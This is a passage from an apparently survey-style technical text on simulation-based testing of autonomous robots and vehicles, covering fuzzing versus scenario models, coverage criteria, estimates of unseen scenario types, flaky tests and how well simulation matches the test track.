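The "model" in G-Model is a neural network that learns what normal scenarios look like and then produces unusual ones. It has no graph, automaton or list of situations to cover, so CureFuzz's four wins out of five over G-Model are not evidence against flow graphs. G-Model won in the navigation game, but the crashes it found clustered at the edges of the playing field, while CureFuzz's were spread more widely.

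Crash counts like these depend heavily on how the fuzzers are implemented. In the July 2026 study, MDPFuzz found twelve times as many crashes as CureFuzz on BipedalWalker, but it had found only a fifth as many in the earlier study. The main reason for the change is probably speed. He and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds of analysis per test for the original MDPFuzz on this task and 0.01 for CureFuzz. A replication study then found that simpler rules often worked better than MDPFuzz's check for unfamiliar states, and Kang and colleagues used a version revised to reflect this. It ran 359,000 tests in 12 hours, compared with 6,600 in the original experiment, though the hardware was also different. CureFuzz discarded seeds so strictly that it ran out of them early. It found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in all five repetitions, the same as the number of starting seeds, so it may have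 dropped each seed after its first crash.

### What a relevant run costs

Suppose a tester needs $R$ runs in which a requirement's precondition is true, and a share $p$ of all runs meet it. The total cost is

$$C = M + \frac{R}{p}\,(g + s + c),$$

where $M$ is the cost of building the model, and $g$, $s$ and $c$ are the costs of generating, simulating and checking one run. A fuzzer has some set-up cost too, because somebody has to write the mutations and the validity checks, but it is usually smaller.

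If 10 percent of fuzzed runs and 60 percent of generated runs meet the precondition, getting 300 relevant runs takes 3,000 fuzzed runs or 500 generated ones. At five minutes per simulation, and with almost no time spent on generation and checking, that is 250 hours for the fuzzer and about 42 for the generator. These percentages are invented, but a factor of six is plausible because STADA needed about a sixth as many simulations as random placement to reach the same coverage. A fuzzer with good feedback might do better than random placement. If 30 percent of its runs met the precondition, it would need 83 hours, and the difference would shrink from 208 hours to 42.

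The simulator time saved has to cover the cost of building the model. If an hour on the simulator costs 1 euro and an hour of an engineer's time costs 80 euros, saving 208 simulator hours pays for about two and a half hours of modelling, which is less than any of the models by Araiza-Illan and colleagues took. At these prices, a model for a single campaign is a poor investment unless the team can't wait the more than ten days that the fuzzer would need on one simulator. If the team repeats the tests for ten versions of the software, the saving pays for 26 hours of modelling and upkeep.

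Modelling is even harder to justify when the simulator is fast. The revised MDPFuzz needed about 0.12 seconds per BipedalWalker test, so 3,000 runs would take six minutes. A scenario model is easiest to justify when simulations are slow, the precondition is rare and the tests will be run many times. For a tester who would accept any failure, the more relevant comparison is the effort needed to find each one, and a fuzzer has an advantage there because it searches for failures directly.

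### Making the search cheaper

Another way to save time is to make $s$ smaller. *A Search-Based Framework for Automatic Generation of Testing Environments for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) describes AmbieGen, which searches for scenarios using a simplified model of the system under test and runs only the results in the full simulator. One system it tests is a thermostat that must keep a room within one degree of a schedule. For the simplified model, the team fitted exponential heating and cooling curves to several months of measurements from a real room. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best scenarios so far, evaluated 50,000 schedules in about two minutes. A full simulation of a robot or car can take several minutes per scenario, and even at one minute each, 50,000 would take about 35 days.

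AmbieGen searches for scenarios that cause a large deviation from the required behaviour and differ greatly from their parent scenarios, so that it does not return many copies of one failure. In full simulations, it revealed an average of 9 failures in two hours for a robot that avoids obstacles and 14 for a car that keeps to its lane. However, the search can target only problems that exist in its simplified model. For example, a model without a camera cannot guide the search towards scenarios where low sun blinds a car's camera and the car leaves its lane.

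*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, November 2026) decides for each scenario whether a simple simulator, which takes less compute, is good enough. It first runs a sample of scenarios in a simple and a detailed simulator and records whether the two agree on pass or fail. It then trains a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario's parameters. During the search, a scenario goes to the simple simulator if the classifier's score for agreement exceeds 0.8, and to the detailed one otherwise. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested the driving software Autoware Mini in emergency braking and cut-ins, and the motion planner FrenetiX, which RoadLogic uses to drive its cars, in highway lane changes.

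The two simulators gave the same result for 78.5 percent of the Autoware scenarios and 62.3 percent of the FrenetiX scenarios, but that result was nearly always a pass. The table gives the average number of failures per campaign that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Simulators used | Emergency braking | Cut-in | Lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| detailed only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
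| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31 percent fewer detailed simulations. A control experiment by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that only part of this gain comes from the classifier, although they credit the classifier for it. In the experiment, they chose the simulator at random for each scenario. SimFusion outperformed this version by 17 percent for Autoware and 22 percent for FrenetiX. Random choice would thus have found about 36 lane-change failures, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone.

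Preparing the training data also takes time. For emergency braking, SimFusion needed 44 seconds per failure, or 62 if the 7.4 hours of preparation are spread over six campaigns. With a single campaign, it would need about 150 seconds, slightly more than the roughly 140 for the detailed simulator alone. Like a scenario model, the classifier is worth preparing only if the team uses it repeatedly.

SimFusion is also much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of runs that had passed in the simple simulator and repeated them in the detailed one, where 20 percent of the emergency-braking runs and 16 percent of the lane changes failed.

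### Fuzzing inside a scenario model

A tester can also use a model to choose the situations and a fuzzer to choose their numerical values. SimFusion does this to some extent. In its emergency-braking tests, a pedestrian always crosses in front of the car, and the search varies only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off.

For the corridor robot, the automaton would supply the twelve abstract scenarios, and a falsification program would use 100 runs in each to vary the person's distance and walking speed. That makes 1,200 runs, or 100 hours at five minutes each. The search doesn't have to find the combination of a person and an open door by chance, since one of the twelve scenarios contains both, and the robustness score can guide it to the worst distance. If nothing fails, the tester can say that every listed situation occurred and that a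 search for failures in each found none. This is a stronger claim than either method supports alone, but it gives no bound on the failure rate.

Tuncali and colleagues use a similar division of labour when there are too many combinations to try them all. They cover the discrete choices with a covering array, a small set of tests that contains every combination of any $t$ choices. Suppose a car can be blue or white and a hatchback or a van, and a pedestrian can wear blue or white trousers. Of the eight combinations, four are enough to include every pair:

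| Car colour | Car type | Trousers |
|---|---|---|
| blue | hatchback | blue |
| blue | van | white |
| white | hatchback | white |
| white | van | blue |

Such combinations matter for learned image recognition. In one example, a neural network missed a white car but detected another white car of a different type in the same place. Falsification then searches the continuous quantities. A fault that requires all three choices at once can still go undetected, because half of the three-way combinations are left out.

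*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, by Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), gets its graph from the simulator. The system under test is a learned controller that plays Super Mario Bros. A depth-first search tries actions until it completes a level, and backs up whenever Mario dies. Because the same action can have different results, the search repeats each action. It needs $\log(1-0.9)/\log(1-0.1) \approx 22$ repetitions to have a 90 percent chance of seeing, at least once, an outcome that has a probability of 10 percent.

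Boundary states are the points on the successful path where the search had to back up, and a wrong move from one of them leads to a loss. For a safety test, the program replays the recorded actions up to a boundary state and then lets the learned player take over for 40 steps. A player with only two moves failed about 10 percent of these tests, and the player with the most moves failed about 38 percent. A fuzzer then mutates the successful path to produce many other paths through the level, and the learned player has to continue from these too. The search took a few minutes on a laptop and the fuzzing a few hours, while training took several days on a cluster. But the method needs a simulator that lets a program undo an action and try another, and the search must be able to finish the level.

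Many fuzzers contain a small scenario model. AmbieGen draws its first roads from a graph with three states (straight, left and right), whose probabilities make long straight stretches unlikely. In MDPFuzz's version of BipedalWalker, the first 20 sections of ground must be flat, and a flat section must separate any two obstacles, so that a good controller can always get through. These rules define a finite automaton, although Pang and colleagues wrote them as checks on the mutations. If a tester writes such rules as an automaton, the fuzzer can reject an invalid mutation before simulating it, and the tester can see afterwards which transitions the campaign never used.

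## What does coverage of a scenario model show?

A coverage criterion lists items that the tests should exercise, and the coverage score is the fraction of those items that they did exercise. *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a tool for checking driving data, defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a data set includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody has a complete list of these, so nobody can calculate that fraction. A flow graph or an automaton provides a list that a program can count, but the score then measures how much of the model the tests exercised, and any conclusion about the world requires further assumptions.

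### States, transitions and paths

Graph coverage criteria differ in what they count. The table gives the smallest number of scenarios that meets each criterion for the hospital corridor and door, using the two models of the same twelve scenarios.

| What the tests must include | Automaton | Flow graph |
|---|---|---|
| every state or node | 1 | 4 |
| every transition or edge | 4 | 12 |
| every two transitions or edges in a row | 6 | 12 |
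| every path | 12 | 12 |

A single scenario with the longest wait passes through all six states of the automaton. Covering all the automaton's transitions takes four scenarios, because each scenario uses exactly one of the four "open" transitions. The flow graph has a separate edge for each pairing of a corridor condition with a waiting time, so covering its edges takes all twelve scenarios. Full edge coverage can therefore take four scenarios or twelve, depending on how the engineer drew the model.

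The robot that never detects people fails only in the scenario "person, open". There are 36 ways to cover the automaton's transitions with four scenarios, and 24 of them omit this one. A set of six scenarios that covers every two transitions in a row always includes it, because "person" and "open" are consecutive transitions. Such a set could still miss a fault that appears only after a person and a three-step wait. Only the full set of twelve scenarios combines every corridor condition with every waiting time.

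### Combinations of parameters

Combinatorial coverage requires a covering array, like the one for car colours and trousers in the previous section. An array has strength t if every combination of values for any t parameters appears in it at least once. The array in that example had strength two.

Suppose the corridor can also have three kinds of lighting and three kinds of floor. There are now 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, but twelve well-chosen tests still include every pair of values. Covering every triple takes at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests. The twelve tests get very different scores at different strengths:

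| Items counted | Number of items | Covered by the twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| pairs of values | 63 | 100% |
| triples of values | 135 | at most 36% |
| complete combinations | 108 | 11% |

Only one of the twelve tests combines a person with an open door, so that combination is tested under only one kind of lighting. If the robot misses people only in dim light, that test has a one-in-three chance of using dim light. Pairwise coverage is a good tradeoff if most faults depend on at most two parameters, but the coverage score doesn't measure whether they do.

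*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes combinatorial testing as a way to keep the number of tests feasible with certain coverage guarantees, and notes that ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of the safety standard ISO 21448, suggests it. Those guarantees apply only to the listed values, so someone still has to choose the values, such as which kinds of lighting to include.

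### Relations, signals and bins

Many situations depend on where objects are relative to each other, so a tester can also count arrangements of objects in a scene. *Testing Autonomous Vehicles with the Systematic Generation of Traffic Situations* proposes generating these arrangements with a graph-modelling tool that refines partial models, which leave some details open. As in STADA, the number of graphs grows very fast. With two yes-or-no relations between every ordered pair of objects, four objects allow $2^{24}$ graphs, or nearly 17 million.

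Many of these graphs are physically impossible or mirror images of others, so the coverage score depends on whether the tester removes them. VIVAS realised 90 of its 144 selected scenarios (63 percent) with the controller Interfuser. Those 90 scenarios are 2 percent of the 4,096 combinations in its grid.

For controllers built as dataflow models, in which blocks pass signals to one another, the items to cover can be features of signals. A tester might require the measured distance to a person to stay constant, fall steadily, jump and oscillate, each in at least one test. Tests that use only constant inputs would cover just the first of these. The score also depends on a threshold that somebody has to choose for how large a change counts as a jump.

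Continuous quantities such as distance and speed have to be divided into bins before a program can count them. Suppose a tester makes 20 runs, drawing the person's distance at random between 0 and 4 metres and the robot's speed between 0 and 0.8 metres per second. The expected score depends almost entirely on the grid:

| Bins per quantity | Cells | Expected share of cells covered |
|---|---|---|
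| 2 | 4 | 99.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 72% |
| 10 | 100 | 18% |
| 20 | 400 | 5% |

The placement of bin boundaries also matters. If "near" means within 2 metres, a bin from 1 to 3 metres includes both distances at which the robot must stop and distances at which it need not. A run at 2.5 metres then covers the bin without testing the requirement.

Some measures do not use bins. In *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues propose a score for fuzzing that treats each crash as a point in a continuous space, such as the positions on a race track. A new crash never lowers the score, an identical one leaves it unchanged, and one far from the others raises it more than one close by. They contrast this with an earlier measure that divides the road into blocks and counts how many the car crosses. Their score is useful for comparing fuzzers, but it cannot measure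 how thoroughly a safe controller was tested, because a controller that never crashed would score zero however varied its tests were.

### From a covered model to a tested system

Covering the model shows that a system was tested thoroughly only if three conditions hold. The model must include everything that affects the controller's behavior. The planned scenarios must actually occur in the simulator. And scenarios that the model puts in one class must have the same result, so that one run can stand for all of them.

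The example of the person who turns back in the corridor showed that a model can leave out something important and still get a perfect coverage score. A model can also become incomplete later. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* points out that the real world changes, so engineers have to keep updating both the description of the operational design domain and its coverage. If the hospital replaces the door with one that can close again after opening, the score of twelve out of twelve no longer applies to the current building.

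Still, writing the list can reveal gaps. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, give the example of a car overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If the developers never thought of this case, no code or requirement addresses it, so neither code coverage nor requirements coverage would lead a tester to it. A tester who lists vehicle widths and kinds of manoeuvre separately, then combines them, gets the case automatically. Hawkins and Alexander argue that because this method defines tests so indirectly, the analysts are less likely to repeat the developers' wrong assumptions. The argument is plausible, but it is strongest when the analysts and the developers are different people.

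Whether the planned scenario occurs depends on the system under test, so it can change with every new version. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that changes lanes into a gap between two others. One version of its software gets too close to the car in front, and the test reveals the fault. A second version keeps larger distances and never enters the gap, so the same test no longer contains a lane change. The tester therefore has to calculate the coverage score from what happened in the runs and recalculate it for each version.

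Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt similarly conclude that replaying recorded drives as tests is generally equivalent to random testing, because a recording that tests one system well may be irrelevant to another. They recommend deriving new tests for each system.

### Why one run may not represent its class

Hawkins and Alexander call the third premise the uniformity hypothesis: either every situation in a class causes the same faulty behaviour or none does. This hypothesis is easiest to defend for ordinary code. If a program contains the line "stop if a person is within 2 metres", a tester can split distances into two classes at 2 metres, and the program will take the same branch for every distance in a class.

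A learned controller has no such line to provide the boundary. Downing and Bultan note that neural networks are known to be sensitive to small changes in their input. *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks* (Mori, Liang and colleagues, 2022) formalises and evaluates the step that turns continuous parameters into discrete ones. Suppose the hospital robot's network fails to detect a person between 1.4 and 1.5 metres away, perhaps because of how the person's legs overlap with the door frame in the image. Tests at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres cover every class of distance and all pass, so they don't reveal the fault.

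Ordinary variation between scenarios is enough to raise this objection. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception* states that if two similar concrete scenarios pass, it is generally unclear whether the ones between them would. The best-known examples of this sensitivity are tiny changes to an image that an attacker calculates. These matter less in a corridor, because people walking past a robot are unlikely to produce them by chance.

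Researchers proposed neuron coverage as an analogue of code coverage for neural networks. It measures how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, report that several studies have since questioned whether it is useful for guiding tests.

One reply to the objection is to make the classes finer. Testing distances from 0 to 4 metres at 10-centimetre intervals would hit the robot's blind spot and take only 40 tests. If the failure also depends on the person's walking speed and direction, and occurs in an equally narrow range of each, the grid needs $40^3$ = 64,000 tests, or 222 days of simulation at five minutes each. With six such parameters it needs about four billion tests. A coarser grid needs fewer, but *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing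 for Automated Driving* (2020) warns that reducing continuous ranges to finite sets of values can eliminate rare, critical combinations before testing starts. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* estimates that, under its assumptions, validating highly automated vehicles requires about ten times as many scenarios as can feasibly be simulated.

Time must also be divided into steps. Putze and colleagues drew 500 concrete scenarios for each of several step sizes and found that no step size was best in general. With 3-second steps, their solver could not produce any valid overtaking manoeuvre, even though the scenario lasted 24 seconds. A scenario class can therefore appear impossible only because the time steps are too long.

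Another reply is to draw many random scenarios from each class. By the rule of thumb for clean runs, if 300 runs in a class all pass, we can be 95 percent confident that the controller fails in at most about 1 percent of the class. Testing all twelve corridor classes this way takes 3,600 runs. If the blind spot depends only on distance, it occupies 2.5 percent of its class, and 300 runs will almost certainly find it. If it occupies one part in 64,000, 300 runs will miss it 99.5 percent of the time. The 1 percent bound is still correct in that case, because the failure is much rarer than 1 percent.

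Hauer and colleagues point out that if tests are chosen at random, dividing the scenarios into classes beforehand is not generally better than drawing from the whole set. Suppose 9 out of 100 scenarios fail, and the tester can run two. Drawing both from the whole set finds a failure about 17 percent of the time. If the tester instead divides the set into a class of 90 and a class of 10 and draws one scenario from each, the chance is 90 percent when all nine failures are in the small class and 10 percent when they are all in the large one. Classes help find faults when they separate scenarios that are likely to fail from the rest, and to define such classes the tester needs some idea of what might go wrong.

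Hauer and colleagues therefore recommend searching for extreme scenarios within each class, because failures tend to be more common at the boundaries. A falsification program can do this if its score improves as scenarios get closer to a failure. It is less likely to find the blind spot at 1.4 metres, which is in the middle of the range, with little sign of it at nearby values on either side.

Once a test has failed, the tester can also try similar scenarios. *Scenic* (2020), which describes the scene language that STADA uses, does this for a neural network that detects cars in images. Starting from one image that the network got wrong, the experimenters kept most of the scene fixed and varied one or a few features at a time. They found that the model of the car, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error. They then described the whole family of difficult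 images in Scenic, replaced 10 percent of the network's training images with new ones from that family, and retrained it. The classes here came from the network's behaviour instead of an engineer's guess, so their members are more likely to behave alike.

The objection is strong against the claim that one run per class is enough for a learned controller. It is much weaker against using classes to decide how to allocate runs, because sampling and searching within a class do not require its members to behave alike.

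### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Hawkins and Alexander ran the most direct test of this, and the result was disappointing for supporters of coverage. A simulated car had to find a target on a randomly generated map of roads and junctions without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road or crossing the centre line. They classified each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the last junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. They arbitrarily chose six levels for each distance, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

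They planted seven faults in the car's software, one at a time. One halved the range at which the car could detect road markings, and another made it check for obstacles in the wrong direction while overtaking. The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. A random method ran every map it generated and had the same computing time. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

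| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |

The coverage-guided method more than doubled the coverage but found the same number of different faults as the random method. Each of its maps was slightly more likely to reveal a fault, but the random method ran more maps and so detected planted faults more often in total, about 980 times compared with about 860. The coverage-guided maps' advantage may come mostly from their longer routes, which gave the car more opportunities to go wrong, rather than from their variety. The two faults with the largest difference, 16 percentage points, occur only while the car is overtaking, and a car overtakes more often on a long route.

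In a further experiment, Hawkins and Alexander varied coverage between 38 and 68 percent and measured the share of runs that found a fault. Coverage explained only about 17 percent of the variation in that share ($r^2$ = 0.1681). This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because a more varied set of tests should find more distinct faults but won't necessarily find a fault in a larger share of runs.

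The faults in the experiment were also too easy to find for coverage to show much benefit. Hawkins and Alexander used only the seven of their 20 planted faults that were easy to trigger, and both methods found all seven. They could not use the harder ones because the car's software was immature. Even with no planted fault, about a third of the runs had an accident, and the program counted such accidents as detections of whatever fault was present. The results show that coverage adds little when faults are easy to find. Hawkins and Alexander expect it to be more valuable for mature systems, where the remaining faults need unusual combinations of conditions, but did not test this.

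More favourable evidence comes from *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), which shortens driving recordings used to test Apollo, Baidu's driving system. If varied content finds faults, removing repetitive stretches should lose few of them. The shortened recordings kept 98.8 percent of the faults on average. The lowest reported figure was 92.3 percent, for traffic-light detection on one set of recordings. The missing faults may have been brief glitches in frames that the method discarded.

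The same study ranked stretches of driving by how rare their content was and found that rarer content generally went with more faults, though there were exceptions. For traffic-light detection, the ranking was best at putting faults among the first few stretches, but on two of the sets another method found faults earlier on average. These results support the idea that variety matters more than the number of hours driven, but they do not show that raising the score on a scenario model would reveal faults that the original recordings missed.

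A coverage criterion can also direct effort away from a fault. In the table-leg experiment by Araiza-Illan and colleagues, the random tests covered fewer groups of exchanges than the model-based ones but caught the robot closing its hand too near the person far more often. The groups did not include how close the person was, so coverage of them was a poor guide to this fault.

### Estimating what is still missing

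Lists of situations tend to grow as people look further. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), a search program found 12 to 14 types of collision in each of three runs with unconstrained scenarios. These included four types that had not appeared in the paper's earlier experiments. A tester who had treated the earlier list as complete would have reported full coverage while missing these four types.

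de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all the relevant aspects of the operational design domain. Their method describes scenarios with tags. Experts choose the tags, so, as Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, point out, it cannot detect an unknown kind of scenario that no tag describes.

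Hauer and colleagues instead estimate how much driving data a team needs before it can expect to have seen every type of scenario. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem. A football fan who buys pictures of players at random wants to know how many to buy for a complete set. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number is

$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx.$$

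To check whether the team's list of known types is missing one, Hauer and colleagues add a hypothetical type with probability $p_{\text{new}}$ and reduce the others so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. A program then draws samples until it has seen every type, and repeats this many times. $S$ is the number of samples that is enough in 95 percent of the repetitions. If the team has collected more than $S$ samples and found nothing new, it concludes with 95 percent confidence that no unknown type has a probability of $p_{\text{new}}$ or more.

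Roßberg and colleagues applied the method to drone recordings of German highways. A neural network sorted three-second scenarios, each with up to nine vehicles, into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The table compares their results with three of the artificial distributions that Hauer and colleagues created for their experiments.

| Data | Known types | Samples needed for $p_{\text{new}}$ = 0.001 | For $p_{\text{new}}$ = 0.00001 |
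|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer, highway | 15 | 2,991 | 332,544 |
| Hauer, highway | 45 | 3,001 | 333,595 |
| Hauer, city | 30 | 46,007 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg, highway | 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| Roßberg, highway | 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg, highway | 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types does not seem to affect the result, and Roßberg and colleagues see their own figures as contradicting this. The two can be reconciled because $S$ depends mainly on the rarest type, known or hypothetical. If the hypothetical type is by far the rarest, $S$ is about $3/p_{\text{new}}$, the same rule of thumb as for clean test runs. This gives 3,000 and 300,000, close to most of the figures. The two values near 333,000 are about 11 percent too high and probably contain an error, since all the known types in those rows are far more common than the hypothetical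 one. In the city distribution, the rarest known types have a probability of only 0.0001, so waiting for all of them takes much longer than waiting for a new type with a probability of 0.001.

Finer categories have the same effect because some of them are rare. Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 scenarios for training. If a category contained only one of them, it would take about 3 × 9,841, or 29,500, samples to see that category again with 95 percent confidence. This is very near the figure for 128 categories. Whether the data are complete therefore depends on the choice of categories. At $p_{\text{new}}$ = 0.001, the training data are more than sufficient for 64 categories and far from sufficient for 128. Fewer categories require fewer samples but group dissimilar scenarios together, and Roßberg and colleagues know of no reliable measure for finding the right number.

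They also balanced the data so that keeping to the lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common. Drivers keep to their lane most of the time, so the probabilities do not describe ordinary traffic. The calculation of $S$ is valid for the balanced data, but a scenario with a probability of 0.001 in that data does not necessarily occur once in every thousand scenarios on the road.

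The statement also applies to only one type at a time. Suppose there are a thousand unknown types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. After 50,000 samples, about 600 of them would still be missing, and together they would make up 0.6 percent of traffic, even though it would still be true that no unknown type reaches one in 10,000. A team can get a stronger result by finalizing its list before checking it against fresh recordings. If 50,000 new, independent samples contain nothing outside the list, all the unknown types together have a probability of at most about 0.006 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

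Independent scenarios are hard to collect, since those recorded on the same road on the same morning resemble each other. Hauer and colleagues also warn that more data from flat country will probably not include the scenarios common in the mountains. For the hospital robot, recordings from one corridor would give little information about a ward with a different layout.

Even with good recordings, the hospital would need about three years of independent trips with no unlisted events to show, with 95 percent confidence, that such events happen no more than once a year in total.

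## When does a simulated result count as evidence of safety?

A hospital can hardly observe a corridor for three years before admitting a robot, so most early evidence has to come from simulation. A passed simulator run supports a claim about the real corridor only if the robot would pass the same scenario again, the simulator resembles the corridor closely enough, and the oracle was right to pass the run. A perfect coverage score does not establish any of these conditions.

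### Scenarios that pass once and fail once

A test is flaky if repeating it unchanged can change the verdict. Timing is one possible cause. If the simulated physics, the sensors and the controller run as separate programs, a camera image may reach the controller a few milliseconds later on a busy computer. The robot then brakes a little later, which can change the outcome of a close encounter. Another possible cause is that some controllers use random numbers. To narrow down the cause, an engineer can record the sensor data from one run and feed it to the controller several times. If the commands differ, the controller is at least part of the cause.

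Flaky failures that look like the simulator's fault can also happen on a real robot, where images can arrive late too. If the robot hits people whenever an image is 50 milliseconds late, the hospital should know.

If a robot fails a scenario in 20 percent of runs, a tester who runs the scenario five times and takes the majority verdict will record a pass 94 percent of the time. Repairs are also hard to check, because a robot that still has the fault passes a single rerun 80 percent of the time. It takes 14 clean reruns to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 percent, which is 70 minutes for one scenario at five minutes per run.

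*Automated Test Validators for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2025) aims to run fewer simulations by filtering out tests beforehand. Its test validators are conditions on a test's inputs, meant to remove tests that violate a requirement's precondition, lie outside the operational design domain, or are so harmless that the result is predictable. A program infers the conditions from earlier tests and their verdicts, using either decision trees and rules or genetic programming, a genetic algorithm applied to candidate conditions.

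Genetic programming needs a score for each candidate. Jodat and colleagues compared three formulas from fault localisation, a technique that looks for the faulty line in a program by checking which lines the failing tests execute. Here a condition on the inputs takes the place of the line. If $f$ of the $F$ failing tests and $p$ of the $P$ passing tests satisfy the condition, the usual forms of the formulas are

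$$\text{Tarantula} = \frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P}, \qquad \text{Naish} = f - \frac{p}{P+1}, \qquad \text{Ochiai} = \frac{f}{\sqrt{F\,(f+p)}}.$$

An invented example with 100 tests, of which 25 failed, shows how differently they behave:

| Condition | Failing tests that satisfy it | Passing tests that satisfy it | Tarantula | Naish | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very narrow | 1 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 0.20 |
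| useful | 20 | 5 | 0.92 | 19.93 | **0.80** |
| very broad | 21 | 75 | 0.46 | **20.01** | 0.43 |

Of the three formulas, only Ochiai gives the useful condition the highest score. Tarantula scores a condition that describes a single failure highest, and Naish one that nearly every test satisfies. This may help explain why the validators built with Ochiai were significantly more accurate than those built with the other two formulas. The Ochiai validators also outperformed decision trees and rules.

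The case studies came from aerospace, networking and automated driving. A validator learns from test verdicts, so flaky verdicts, which can change when the same test is rerun, could mislead it. To check this, Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, describes running the same set of tests ten times to produce ten sets of verdicts to learn from. Across four networking and driving systems with flaky behaviour, the accuracy of the Ochiai validators varied by only 4 percent on average.

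Jodat and colleagues also compared the inferred conditions with technical standards and earlier empirical results. On average, 88.7 percent of the conditions aligned or overlapped with a known precondition violation, domain limit or safe case. That figure includes partial matches, where the document contains something missing from the condition.

A validator reduces the amount of testing by skipping scenarios it classes as harmless, but those scenarios can't be counted as passes. If one of them is actually dangerous, the failure never appears in the log. To use the results as safety evidence, a tester can run a random sample of the skipped scenarios and apply the rule of thumb for clean runs.

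### From one simulator to another, and to the track

Repeating a run cannot reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. Sorokin and colleagues define a simulator's fidelity as how accurately it reproduces sensing, vehicle dynamics and interactions with the surroundings. Their simple simulator for Autoware Mini gives the driving software the exact position of every obstacle, so the software cannot fail to detect a pedestrian. Their detailed simulator computes laser-sensor readings, and the software has to detect the pedestrian from those.

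Crude simulators can still find faults. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which a low-fidelity simulation revealed bugs in a robot's navigation. A failure in a crude simulator gives the engineer something to investigate, and it does little harm if it turns out to be spurious. A pass is much weaker evidence. In the SimFusion experiment, some tests that passed in the crude simulator failed in the detailed one.

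Another option is to run each scenario in several detailed simulators and discard failures that occur in only one. This multiplies the computation required and can discard real failures, because the simulator that produces the failure may be the accurate one. If all the simulators overestimate tyre grip, their results will be wrong in the same way, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

Only physical runs can establish how well a simulator matches the world. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) formally specified scenarios and safety properties, generated test cases in simulation, and ran a selection of them with a real autonomous vehicle on an industrial test track. After analysing the data, they concluded that simulation can be effective at identifying test cases to run on the track, and that engineers can systematically evaluate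 and bridge the gap between simulation and track testing.

A simulator can be accurate enough to help testers choose good track tests without being accurate enough to replace those tests. It is useful for choosing tests if it ranks dangerous scenarios above harmless ones most of the time. Its results can replace track tests only if scenarios that pass in simulation also reliably pass on the track. Testers can't check this by repeating only the simulated failures on the track, so they also have to repeat a random sample of the simulated passes. If a sample of 20 all pass on the track, up to 14 percent of all simulated passes could still fail there, at 95 percent confidence.

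This limits what additional simulation can achieve. For scenarios drawn in the same way in both settings,

$$P(\text{fails on the track}) \le P(\text{fails in simulation}) + P(\text{fails on the track} \mid \text{passes in simulation}).$$

With 300 clean simulated runs and 20 clean track runs, the bound is about 1 + 14 = 15 percent. Ten times as many simulated runs lower it only to about 14 percent, whereas 280 more track runs would lower it to about 2 percent. (Because the bound combines two estimates, each with 95 percent confidence, the overall confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90 percent.)

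A comparison with hardware can also use measured values instead of verdicts. Jodat's thesis runs random tests on a simulated home-office network and on the physical equipment, and compares the results by their means and average absolute error. The error matters because two sets of results can have the same mean even when individual tests disagree badly.

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) applied two drone-testing tools to ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. Surrealist uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate difficult simulated tests, and Aerialist is the test bench. The six-month evaluation at the robot's manufacturer, ANYbotics, included a survey of eight of its engineers. This is a realistic setting for judging whether automatic test generation fits into a company's work. However, engineers'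 opinions cannot establish how often a simulated pass holds for the physical robot. Measuring that requires matched simulated and physical runs, like those on the test track.

### When the oracle is wrong

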